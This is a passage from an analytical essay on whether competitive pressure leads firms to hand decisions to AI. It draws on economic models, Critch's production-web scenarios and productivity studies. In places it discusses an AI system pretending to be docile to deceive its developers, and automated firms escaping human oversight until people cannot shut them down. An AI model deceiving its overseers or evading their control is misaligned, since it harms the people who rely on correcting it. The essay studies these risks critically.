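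Biologists commonly define a domesticated animal as one whose reproduction people control. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated by that test, because developers decide which models to train, release and withdraw. They add that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, as people have bred some dogs to fight. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, an essay version of the argument, also concedes that breeding has changed dogs only superficially, since they still bite and resist going to the vet.

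Hendrycks could answer that a clever system might work out what its developers are selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain where its selfishness came from. This reply supports their thesis about the origin of selfishness but offers little reassurance about safety, and they admit it would be small consolation to people destroyed by a deceptive AI.

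They point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed. Airlines advertise their safety because passengers care about it, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since AI has far more uses than a reactor and its developers understand it less well. But people can breed selectively without understanding the mechanism, though they make more mistakes. Farmers bred crops for centuries without knowing about DNA, and occasionally produced a poisonous potato.

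Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for one case. If AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power and money without human supervision, selection could well produce dominant, self-preserving systems. Even then, selection might not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan their own successors. Boudry restated this position in a 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, which discusses a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The three distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They warn that AI able to evolve could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Boudry agrees that everything depends on who controls reproduction, but thinks feral AI is further off than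 they suggest.

### Who breeds the firms?

Hendrycks and his critics mostly debate which AI systems spread, whereas the disempowerment argument is about which organisations spread. Hendrycks makes claims about both, sometimes in the same paragraph. He writes that companies and countries that resist handing decisions to AI will be outcompeted, which could be true even if every AI system were perfectly obedient.

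| | Selecting AI systems | Selecting organisations |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Goals, skills and constraints of the systems | Share of decisions handed to AI |
| What counts as success | Developers copy the system and users adopt it | The firm or state grows or survives |
| Who does the choosing | Developers, buyers, regulators | Customers, lenders, investors |
| What people fear | Selfish systems | Institutions that no longer need people |

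Selection among AI systems and selection among organisations can each happen without the other. If every hammer maker licenses the same frozen model, there are no competing AI systems to select among, but firms that use the model for more of their decisions may still outgrow the others. A monopolist could test a hundred models against each other and keep the most profitable, without any selection among firms. This matters for premise 3 because Hendrycks's mechanism requires a stream of new or altered systems, while selection among organisations can happen even if they all use the same frozen model.

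Domestication is a good reply to the claim about AI systems but a poor one to the claim about organisations, because no breeder decides which hammer makers may reproduce. Customers come closest, but they choose hammers by price and quality, without seeing how many of the maker's decisions an AI system made. Investors choose by returns. Darwin described a similar process, unconscious selection, in which people who keep their best animals change the breed over the years without meaning to. Customers who buy the cheapest good hammer might likewise favour firms that delegate heavily to AI, if delegation makes hammers cheaper.

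In the airline example, passengers can see a crash, and a careless airline risks their lives. But when Hammer Co. lets an AI system choose its suppliers, the buyer of a hammer loses nothing he would notice, and any loss of influence falls on society at large. Boudry and Friederich recognise that market competition can have aggregate results that no participant intended. They answer that such competition need not make AI systems selfish, which leaves open what it does to the firms. Some customers may pay extra to deal with people, which would protect human decisions in those trades. Regulators could also act as breeders by making heavy delegation expensive, a possibility that premise 5 rules out.

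Successful domestication of AI may even speed up delegation, because managers will hand more decisions to an obedient system than to one that lies or breaks rules. As developers get better at making models obedient, Hammer Co. has fewer reasons to keep a person on the job.

### Pressure without inheritance

Economists and biologists who doubt that firms evolve usually doubt that firms pass on their traits. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes competitive pressure without relying on inheritance. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front.

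Critch tells several versions of the production web story, in which automated companies come to trade mainly with one another. Firms automate management first in one version and engineering first in another. In one version the companies bypass slow banks by using digital currencies, while in another some banks automate to keep up. People lose control in all of them. Critch describes the pressure to produce as a control loop, a process that detects and corrects departures from some state, as a thermostat does with temperature. Whether change comes through selection or adaptation then makes little difference to the outcome, because machines end up doing the same work whether a bank automates or loses its business to an automated rival.

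Such a loop could follow a simple rule. Suppose a hammer maker wins orders most easily when it delegates 80% of its decisions, and that it notices the orders it loses and closes a quarter of the remaining gap each year. A firm that starts at 20% delegates 35% after one year, 46% after two and 61% after four. No firm has to have offspring, grow faster than another or copy anyone. If a strike pushes the firm back to 30%, it loses more orders and is at 42.5% a year later. Each year's change does have to last, because a firm that slid back to 20% every year would never get past 35%.

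This account assumes instead that managers can see lost orders and respond to them, and that the pressure is strong enough to matter. A monopolist gets no such signal. Critch supports the idea with invented stories, which illustrate the mechanism but do not measure its strength. If the mechanism is right, correcting one AI system or one company would do little, so he also wants ways to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He does not say what that level would be.

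A control loop can also push delegation in either direction. The example assumed the 80% target, which the loop itself does not set. If hammer makers won the most orders when they delegated 30% of decisions, the same pressure would lead a firm delegating 60% to take decisions back from its AI system and hire steel buyers again.

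## Why competing firms hand decisions to AI

Critch's control loop moves firms toward whatever level of delegation wins the most orders, but it doesn't explain why that level should be high. The usual explanation starts with one task that AI does more cheaply or quickly than a person. Rival firms' responses then change which task is worth handing over next.

### How one task leads to another

At Hammer Co., a clerk used to spend an hour drafting a price quote, and a manager spent ten minutes checking it. An AI model now drafts the quote in one minute, so the work takes 11 minutes instead of 70. Customers now get a price the same morning instead of the next day, and some stop waiting for slower firms. Rival hammer makers have to match the speed, lower their prices or accept fewer orders.

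Investors can pressure firms before customers do. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, as Falk and Tsoukalas's *The AI Layoff Trap* recounts. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. After such an announcement, shareholders of other companies may ask why those companies still employ so many people, even if Block's customers have noticed no difference. A company may also credit AI with layoffs it would have made anyway.

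Once the model drafts the quotes, the manager's check is the slowest step. It used to take a seventh of the total time and now takes 10 of the 11 minutes. Dropping the check would save ten minutes, while a faster model could save at most one.

Suppose one quote in 100 contains a mistake that costs $1,000, and the manager catches 80% of the mistakes. Checking saves an average of $8 a quote and takes $6 of her time, so it is worthwhile. Later, rivals start answering within a minute, and Hammer Co. loses one order per 100 quotes because customers have to wait for the check. If an order brings $400 in profit, the delay costs $4 a quote, which raises the cost of checking to $10. Hammer Co. stops checking, although its model is no more reliable than before.

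The firm would keep checking if a mistake cost $1,500, because the check would then save $12. It could also check only the largest quotes. Competition therefore removes human review first where mistakes cost the firm little, even though those mistakes can be costly to others.

More reliable AI can make review harder to maintain. Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 paper by Bastani and Cachon, who found that motivating people to oversee AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI improves. A simple bonus scheme suggests why. If checking a quote takes $6 worth of a manager's effort and she earns a bonus only when she finds a mistake, the bonus has to be at least $600 when one quote in 100 is wrong, and at least $60,000 when one in 10,000 is wrong.

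### Four incentives to adopt AI

Kulveit and colleagues describe four incentives that would drive this process across the economy, the first of which is competitive pressure. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, and they expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can no longer compete. This forecast amounts to premise 2.

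The second incentive is scalability. Copying a model to another factory costs only the computing, while a new steel buyer needs years to learn the job. Suppose an AI buyer costs $200,000 to set up and $20,000 a year per factory, while a human buyer costs $90,000 a year per factory. In the first year, a firm with one factory would pay $220,000 for AI or $90,000 for a human, while a firm with ten factories would pay $400,000 for AI or $900,000 for humans. Large firms would therefore delegate first, and would profit more from delegating as they grew. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to favour firms that can expand in this way.

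Third, firms that employ people must follow rules on minimum wages and safety and pay social security contributions, but few such rules or costs apply to AI. Kulveit and colleagues call such differences governance gaps. If a clerk earns $50,000 and her employer pays another $10,000 in contributions, an AI system that does the same work for $55,000 saves the employer $5,000. Without the contributions, the AI system would cost $5,000 more than the clerk. Firms could therefore delegate some work to AI even where people would be cheaper without these rules and contributions.

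The fourth incentive, anticipatory disinvestment, can take effect before AI is able to do the job. Firms that expect to automate a task stop training people for it, and people stop learning it. Suppose Hammer Co. has 20 steel buyers and two leave each year. If the firm stops training because it expects AI to take over, it has ten buyers left after five years and none after ten. The model has to do more of the buying as the team shrinks, even if it buys worse than the original team did, because a new trainee needs three years to become competent.

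This incentive acts as a ratchet, because a firm can hand decisions to AI more easily than it can take them back. The control loop could in principle lead a firm to take decisions back and hire buyers again. But by the tenth year, Hammer Co. would have to find those buyers among rivals that had also stopped training them, or take three years to train new ones with nobody to teach them. Handing over the decisions might have taken only a few weeks. Delegation can therefore grow even if market conditions favour more of it in half of all years and less in the other half. If it rises by 15 percentage points in the first kind of year and falls by 3 in the second, it rises by an average of 6 points a year.

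Kulveit and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing cycle, because when people expect AI to do the work, fewer learn the skills, and the shortage makes AI more necessary. But a shortage of steel buyers would also raise their pay, which would attract trainees if young people believed the higher pay would last. A firm could train a few buyers as insurance, but it risks losing them to a rival that paid for no training. The argument is plausible for skills that take years to learn, but weak for those a new employee can pick up in a month.

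### The production web

In the first version of Critch's production web story, competing technology companies sell "management assistant" software, which studies a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and even resolve conflicts between them. Companies that don't automate their decisions begin to fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can eventually operate without input from other companies. Within a few years machines replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

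People have little reason to object at first, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Courts that judge companies by their effect on consumers find no harm. The companies pay one another in digital currencies, so auditors learn little about their activities. Even board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep people content. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

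Critch then changes who does what.

| Version | What AI takes over first | How the companies handle money |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' decisions | They bypass slow banks by using digital currencies |
| Engineering first | Programming, then management | As in the first version |
| Banks adapt | Managers' decisions | Some banks automate and keep their customers |
| Flash economy | Bargaining, by software organisations with no staff | They use a new digital currency from the start |

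The "flash economy" is the fastest scenario. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its currency, and developers use it to build organisations that find deals and take a cut. Dozens of these organisations exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. In the version where banks adapt, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract the business.

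Since every version ends the same way, Critch attributes the outcome to the competitive pressure to produce, which he calls a robust agent-agnostic process. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who carries out each step, and robust because it recovers from disturbances. For example, if regulators close one automated builder, others take over its orders. If he is right, someone could predict that machines will replace people without knowing which jobs they will take first.

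The variants support only part of this. Critch changes the order of events but always assumes that companies that automate less fall behind (premise 2) and that governments respond too slowly (premise 5). The stories therefore illustrate that the order may not matter if both premises hold, but they give no reason to believe either. A more demanding variant would let customers or insurers insist on human approval for large contracts, to test whether the web still forms. Critch notes that competition has sometimes raised safety standards and that some agent-agnostic processes protect people. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has also disputed the step from automation to loss of control (premise 4).

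### Why delegation pays more when others delegate

The production web adds a mechanism beyond the four incentives. Its companies negotiate and complete deals faster with each other than with companies that wait for people to decide, so each firm gains more from delegating when its trading partners already delegate.

The more of a firm's suppliers are automated, the more time the firm saves by delegating its own buying to AI. Suppose a steel contract takes 24 hours to agree if either side needs a person's approval, and one hour if neither does. When 10% of its suppliers are automated, a hammer maker that delegates its buying averages 21.7 hours per contract, 2.3 hours less than a firm that keeps people in charge. When 90% are automated, it averages 3.3 hours and saves 20.7.

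If delegation must save at least six hours a contract to be worthwhile, it becomes worthwhile once about 26% of suppliers are automated. Below that level, a firm that delegates loses by it and may well change back. Above it, each firm that delegates makes delegation more attractive to the next. The effect can therefore delay the start of the process as well as speed up the later part, and the other incentives would have to carry firms past the threshold. The effect also makes delegation harder to reverse, because a firm that returned its buying to people when 90% of suppliers were automated would again need a full day for every contract.

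Hila, whose prisoner's dilemma concerned people checking AI output, gives a formula for the payoff to a person who delegates when n others do:

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

The payoff from a way of working is P/C + rn, where P is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes, n is the number of people working the same way, and r is the benefit from each additional person. The benefit from joining the others grows with n, but beyond some point quality falls because mistakes spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Suppose that P/C falls from 8 to 5 as delegation becomes universal, while rn rises from 0 to 4. The payoff rises from 8 to 9 even though the work has become much worse.

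The lock-in that Hila describes could come about as careful users start delegating to AI because refusing puts them at a disadvantage once most others delegate. Hila models individual users, whereas firms have customers who may notice falling quality. Hila accepts that lock-in could break down if undetected errors became widespread enough.

### When every firm automates and all of them lose

In Hila's dilemma, each player does better by delegating, no matter what the others do. Falk and Tsoukalas derive a similar dilemma for firms, because a firm that replaces its staff keeps all the savings on wages but shares the lost sales with its rivals.

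In a hypothetical isolated town, two firms of equal size each employ 100 people at $1,000 a week per person. AI could do each job for $400 a week. Workers spend 80% of their wages at the two firms, which also sell to outsiders. Anyone who loses a job finds no other income. If one firm replaces all its workers with AI, it saves $60,000 a week, but the town's spending at the two firms falls by $80,000. Because the firms sell the same product at the same price, each loses $40,000 in weekly sales. The table gives the change in each firm's weekly profit, with firm A first.

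| | Firm B keeps its workers | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its workers** | $0, $0 | −$40,000, +$20,000 |
| **Firm A automates** | +$20,000, −$40,000 | −$20,000, −$20,000 |

Each firm is $20,000 better off if it automates, whatever the other does. Both therefore automate, and each ends up $20,000 a week worse off than if neither had. Knowing this in advance doesn't help them, and neither would promising to hold back, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

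The trap exists only while the saving per job lies between two limits. Let s be the saving, ℓ the spending lost for each job, and N the number of firms. A firm automates if s is greater than ℓ/N, its own share of the loss. All the firms lose by it if s is less than ℓ. So the condition for the trap is

ℓ/N < s < ℓ

In the town, that means a saving of $400 to $800 per job. If AI cost $700, the saving would be $300 and neither firm would automate. If AI cost $100, the saving would be $900, and both firms would automate and earn $10,000 more. The owners would then no longer be in a trap, although the workers would still have no wages.

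The number of firms changes only the smallest saving that creates the trap. With 20 equal firms, each would bear a twentieth of the lost spending and would automate to save just over $40 a job. A single owner of the whole market would bear the full loss, so it would not automate. The trap disappears if displaced workers recover more than a quarter of their wages from new jobs or benefits, because the lost spending then falls below the $600 saving. With two firms, a $400 tax on each automated job would also remove the trap by charging each firm for the sales its rival loses.

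Falk and Tsoukalas also study the more realistic case in which each further task costs more to automate than the last. Firms then automate too much even when some automation would benefit all of them. In the illustrative case mentioned earlier, with the integration costs used in the paper's charts, competing firms automate 70% of tasks, twice the 35% they would choose jointly. Each firm would gain about 6% of its original wage bill at the lower rate, but competition eliminates that entire gain. In this version, the excess automation disappears only if displaced workers recover all their lost income.

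In this model, each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so no firm automates in response to a rival. Hammer Co., by contrast, came under pressure because it lost orders to faster competitors.

An extension of the model, in which AI produces more than a worker, comes closer to that kind of pressure. Suppose two hammer makers each sell 100 hammers a week, and one automates and makes 120. It then has 120 of the 220 hammers on the market and receives about 55% of customers' spending. When its rival also automates, both return to 50%, and the price of a hammer has fallen because customers have no more money to spend than before. Better AI therefore gives each firm a stronger reason to automate without raising the industry's joint profits, which Falk and Tsoukalas call a Red Queen effect. They add that customers get more hammers for their money, so better AI may still make people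 better off overall.

Falling wages could slow automation by making workers cheaper, and owners could replace some lost demand by spending their profits. Falk and Tsoukalas find that both effects reduce excess automation but don't eliminate it under plausible conditions. Their model covers one sector for one period, and they say layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which the trap would show up in falling profits. The model also counts tasks, whereas the disempowerment argument concerns decisions, and a firm could automate all its packing while leaving every important decision to people.

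### When staff delegate more than the firm wants

Employees also make some of the choices about delegation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task herself, let AI do it and check the result, or let AI do it unchecked. She chooses the option that is best for her, given how much she values success and how much effort each option takes. The firm cares more about failure than she does and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

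In the model's illustrative settings, the employee succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to her and 14 to the firm, while failure costs her 6 and the firm 12. The firm also bears 30% of the cost of her effort. If she can't spot the AI's mistakes and the task takes effort worth 2, her expected payoff is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 from doing it herself and 3.1 from delegating. She therefore delegates, without any error of judgement or exaggerated faith in AI, and the firm's expected payoff falls from 6.9 to 4.9.

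A better model can make this worse. If the task takes effort worth only 1, she gets 3.5 from doing it herself and 3.1 from delegating, so she does it herself and the firm gets 7.2. If a new release succeeds 70% of the time, she gets 3.8 from delegating, so she switches and the firm's payoff drops to 6.2. The firm would gain from the switch only if the AI succeeded at least about 74% of the time.

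Employees who are good at finding mistakes produce the opposite result, because they check the work they delegate and do better work than before. The model also predicts that a slight difference in skill can suddenly move someone from doing all of a task to delegating all of it, though the change is gradual when the drawbacks of delegation grow as more is delegated.

To illustrate how the model's quantities can be estimated, Huang and colleagues use data on one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. They count a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, and the AI alone was right in 36.8%. With help, the clinician took about a third less time. This fits the pattern of faster and slightly worse work, but the accuracy gap is two cases out of 38 and could easily be chance.

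In one extension of the model, employees have limited time. Some no longer have time to do the task themselves or check the AI's work thoroughly, so they delegate more or check less. The model doesn't include rival firms, but if Hammer Co. promised to quote prices within the hour, its staff would face the same kind of limit. In another extension, the firm pays employees for checking, and they check more.

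Firms that delegate too much to AI may later pull back. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI whose reliability varies from task to task, finds that staff delegate too much whenever doing the work themselves takes effort. It describes a typical sequence in which managers see strong test results and order staff to use AI, and busy staff then use it for tasks where it does the firm more harm than good. After mistakes, people trust it less and end up using it only where it seems safe.

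A firm may have reason to leave decisions with people even when AI predicts better than they do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 model in which employees stop gathering information once an AI system makes most of the decisions. Suppose Hammer Co.'s AI system picks the best steel supplier 80% of the time. A manager who sees its choice and also phones the suppliers picks the best one 85% of the time, but she phones them only if the decision is hers. If the extra five percentage points are worth more than her salary, the firm earns more by leaving the decision with her, and its rivals have a reason to copy that too.

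## What the evidence says about markets rewarding delegation

Hammer Co.'s steel buying is hypothetical, but premise 2, that organisations which delegate more do better than their rivals, needs real figures. Economists know a good deal about how strongly markets favour better-run firms, and they have begun to measure how much more workers produce when they use AI.

### How strongly markets favour better firms

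Productivity is the amount a plant makes from given labour, machines and materials. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, used census records of American factories to work out why an industry's average productivity rises. Plants may improve, better plants may win market share, or new plants may replace worse ones. Between two census years, the change in the average is

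ΔP = Σ s Δp + Σ (p − P) Δs + Σ Δp Δs + N + X

For each plant open in both years, s is its share of the industry's output in the earlier year, p is its productivity that year, and Δ is the change in either between the two years. P is the industry's average productivity in the earlier year. Σ s Δp is the productivity change within plants. Σ (p − P) Δs is positive if plants that began above average gained market share, and Σ Δp Δs is positive if plants that improved also gained share. N covers new plants and is positive if their productivity was above P. X covers closed plants and is positive if their productivity had been below P.

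Suppose a hammer factory with 20% of the market becomes 10% more productive and grows to 25% of the market. Change inside the plant adds 0.2 × 10 = 2% to the industry's productivity, and the combination of improving and growing adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5%. The formula leaves open whether to count that half point as adaptation or selection. Some economists therefore weight each plant's improvement by the average of its earlier and later market shares, which credits half of it to change inside plants.

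Productivity in the average American manufacturing industry rose by about 10% between 1977 and 1987. Foster and colleagues split the rise both ways.

| Where the growth came from | Using 1977 market shares | Using average market shares |
|---|---|---|
| Change inside plants that stayed open | 48% | 65% |
| Market share moving between those plants | −8% | 10% |
| Plants that improved and grew together | 34% | divided between the rows above |
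| New plants replacing closed ones | 26% | 25% |

The −8% means that, among plants that stayed open, those that were more productive in 1977 did not grow relative to the others by 1987. The Price equation counts the gain from plants that improved while growing as change inside firms, so by its accounting, selection among the survivors slightly lowered productivity. The plants that grew were the ones becoming more productive, which may not be the ones that were productive to begin with. Part of this pattern may be measurement error, because if the census overstated a plant's 1987 output, the plant will seem both to have improved and to have grown.

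New plants also account for less selection than the bottom row suggests, because the formula compares their productivity with the average from ten years earlier. If newcomers made a sixth of all output in 1987 and were exactly as productive as the average plant that year, they would still account for a sixth of the decade's growth. The actual newcomers were slightly less productive in 1987 than plants that had stayed open throughout. Closures are a clearer case of selection, since the plants that shut had been less productive than the rest in 1977.

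Even if selection accounts for everything outside the first row of the right-hand column, it raised productivity by only about 3.6% in ten years. That was a third of the total increase because the plants themselves also improved slowly, by well under 1% a year.

Other studies that Foster and colleagues review put the contribution of change inside plants between 23% and 100%. Some of that variation comes from the business cycle. Calculated with average market shares, change inside plants supplied about half of the growth in slumps and about 80% in recoveries. If heavy delegators have an advantage, selection would spread delegation most during recessions, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on failing firms.

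Output per hour in steel mills rose by about 30% between 1977 and 1987, and change inside mills accounted for 93% of that. Over part of the same period, the typical steelworker's mill shrank from 7,000 workers in 1980 to 4,000 by 1985. Headcount would have wrongly suggested that the market was punishing the mills that modernised. Firms that delegate work to AI may also shed workers as they improve, so tests of premise 2 have to look at sales, profits or survival.

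In American retail, by contrast, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* that virtually all the growth in labour productivity in the 1990s came from more productive new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. But in an earlier working paper, *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, the same economists reported that much of the shift between stores took place within firms. A chain that replaces ten old shops with ten better ones has changed only its own practice, so the retail result is weaker evidence of selection among firms than of selection among stores.

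Newer estimates still vary widely. Foster, Grim and colleagues compared several ways of measuring productivity and found that the movement of business between plants contributed significantly to productivity growth under all of them, though the amount varied. Blackwood, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, found that two common productivity measures have similar relationships to firms' growth and survival, so the reward for productivity is less likely to be an artefact of one method.

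### Gaps that last

Syverson (2010) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that unproductive firms survive alongside productive ones in every industry economists have examined closely, which strong selection ought to prevent. Within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. In China and India the ratio is above five to one.

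The productivity gaps also persist, as premise 1 requires of differences in delegation. When economists predict a plant's productivity from its productivity a year earlier, about 60% to 80% of its lead or lag carries over. If 70% carries over every year, a plant that starts 92% ahead of another will be about 12% ahead after five years. Inheritance is stronger here than in the hammer market, where firms drifted halfway back to the average every year, but it is far from perfect. Random errors in the data also make leads seem to fade faster than they do.

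Syverson adds that more productive firms are more likely to survive in nearly every country, period and industry studied. He also warns that most data record revenue instead of physical output, so a firm that can charge high prices because it has little competition will look efficient. Some firms may therefore survive because of market power. These findings indicate that markets reward productivity almost everywhere, but weakly enough for less productive firms to stay in business for years.

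The size of these gaps also helps in judging how much a productivity gain from AI would matter. If productivity within an industry follows a bell curve on a log scale, Syverson's ratio implies that the median plant would rise to about the 65th percentile by becoming 10% more productive, and to about the 85th by becoming 30% more productive. A 10% gain from delegation would help a firm, but many of its rivals would still be ahead for reasons unrelated to AI.

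### What AI has done for output

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't at a single point in time is a poor way to measure that gain. Foster and colleagues cite a 1996 study of American factories by Doms, Dunne and Troske, which found that plants with advanced technology were more likely to be highly productive, but that adopting the technology was only weakly related to changes in productivity. Plants that were already productive were the ones adopting it. A survey showing that heavy users of AI earn more could reflect the same pattern.

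Randomised trials avoid this problem. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports three experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their programmers an assistant that suggests the next piece of code. Across 4,867 programmers, those using the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced programmers gained most. Programmers still decided what to write and whether to accept each suggestion, so these gains came with very little delegation.

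Later tools write whole changes to a program by themselves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a code change that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before it joins the product. The researchers compared how each programmer's monthly count changed after the programmer started using AI with how it changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

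The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues attribute a 46% increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, though the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The order to use AI had little immediate effect. Output rose about 12% when a programmer started using AI, and the gain grew to about 50% after three months and almost 100% after nine.

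Gains that build up with use slightly support premise 1, because a firm that starts nine months after its rival can't catch up in a week. But they don't protect the leader for long, since any rival can start its own nine months of use right away.

Programmers gained 44% in code collections created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers can't fully separate the effect of the code's age from that of the more modern technology in newer code. Still, the contrast is similar to the one between two theories of growth that Foster and colleagues describe. In one, existing plants can retool for a new technology, and in the other, only new plants can use it. If old software resembles old plants, start-ups may benefit from delegation more than established firms do, and new firms could spread it faster than the manufacturing figures imply.

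The company's spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per programmer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per programmer rose about 1.7 times. Each pull request therefore cost over ten times as much in AI fees. The tool was still cheap compared with salaries. If a programmer costs her employer $15,000 a month, $856 is less than 6% of that, so the tool pays for itself if it makes her work 6% more valuable. He and colleagues can't tell whether it did, because they had no measure of what the added code achieved. They did find that the added pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and repairs, which is evidence against padding.

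Checking could not keep up, because the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by 50%. The company responded much as Hammer Co. did when its manager's check became the slowest step.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

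Late in the study, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically. The share of changes that staff later had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. The researchers caution that this measure misses defects that surface later and code that becomes hard to maintain.

The researchers regard their result as an upper limit for other companies, since this one was enthusiastic about AI, did not cap spending and had a lot of new code. The more serious limitation for premise 2 is that the study includes no competitors. One executive set a target and his staff adapted. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90% in little more than a year, far faster than any market could have raised it by letting some firms outgrow others.

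### Where the gains disappear

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of such gains reaches customers. They used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and Microsoft's data on who was using which AI tool. For each of more than 100,000 programmers, they compared activity after the programmer adopted an AI tool with that of a similar programmer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people had AI.

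With all three generations of tools, from code completion to agents that work alone, programmers produced 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (saved batches of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more finished versions of their software. Agents that work alongside a programmer, considered separately, raised lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

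Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing and launching. They estimate that AI's output and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work at the next stage. A simplified, single-stage version of their model with equal weights makes the consequence visible:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

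Y is finished output, A is the amount of code and H is the human effort at the next stage, all starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises to 1.24. Even if A rose without limit, Y would only approach 1.26, so code-writing tools that raise A beyond 2.8 are worth almost nothing more to the firm.

The firm gains a great deal by delegating the next stage as well. If it hands half of the reviewing to AI and its reviewers get through twice as much as a result, H becomes 2 and Y rises to about 2.27. The firm therefore has the same reason to take people out of the next stage as Hammer Co. had to drop its manager's check. A firm that measures disappointing returns from AI may conclude that it has delegated too much or too little, and the model supports the second conclusion whenever AI can do the next stage well. Whether it can is uncertain at each stage.

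A firm can delegate work to AI, but it still needs customers, and a lack of them can limit its gains. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four large online stores. The number has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. If the number of new apps rose by 30% while total use stayed flat, the average new app would get 23% less use. The share of apps that never reach even a modest audience has also risen. The apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where delegation may pay better.

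The software evidence supports the claim that moderate delegation raises output enough for managers to want more of it, but it doesn't establish that firms that delegate more grow faster or survive longer. A 30% rise in releases would move a typical firm well up its industry's ranking if each release were worth as much as before and cost no more to make. But the app store evidence casts doubt on the first condition, and the company that He and colleagues studied spent heavily on AI to meet its target. A study that followed the sales, profits and closures of many competing firms, starting before some of them delegated, would settle the question.

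### Trading at machine speed

Share trading went through this stage earlier. Over several decades, exchanges replaced shouting and telephones with computers, and trading firms handed programs the decisions that have to be quick: what price to quote, when to withdraw a quote, and when to buy or sell. People still chose the strategy, set limits on how much money to risk, and could switch the programs off.

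A quote goes stale whenever news moves the price of something related. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share at £10.00, and a jump in the stock-index future makes the share worth £10.01. Other firms race to buy at the old price while the first firm races to withdraw its offer. The exchange processes messages in the order they arrive, so the loser gets nothing, however small the margin.

The economists Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races using records of the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, these records include failed orders, so the economists could see who had lost. For the hundred largest companies on the exchange, a race took place about once a minute in each share, and races made up about a fifth of all trading. They most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. A person takes roughly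 a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times as long.

Premise 2 is true without qualification for this task, because a firm that left the decision to a person would lose every race. The programs also don't need to learn anything between races. But the prize is small and comes from other investors. An average race was worth about half of the smallest step by which a price can move, and the economists estimated that the races cost investors about 0.005% of the value traded, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Worldwide that came to something like $5 billion a year. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. This is a nearly pure case of the Red Queen effect, in which each firm has to keep spending on speed because the others do.

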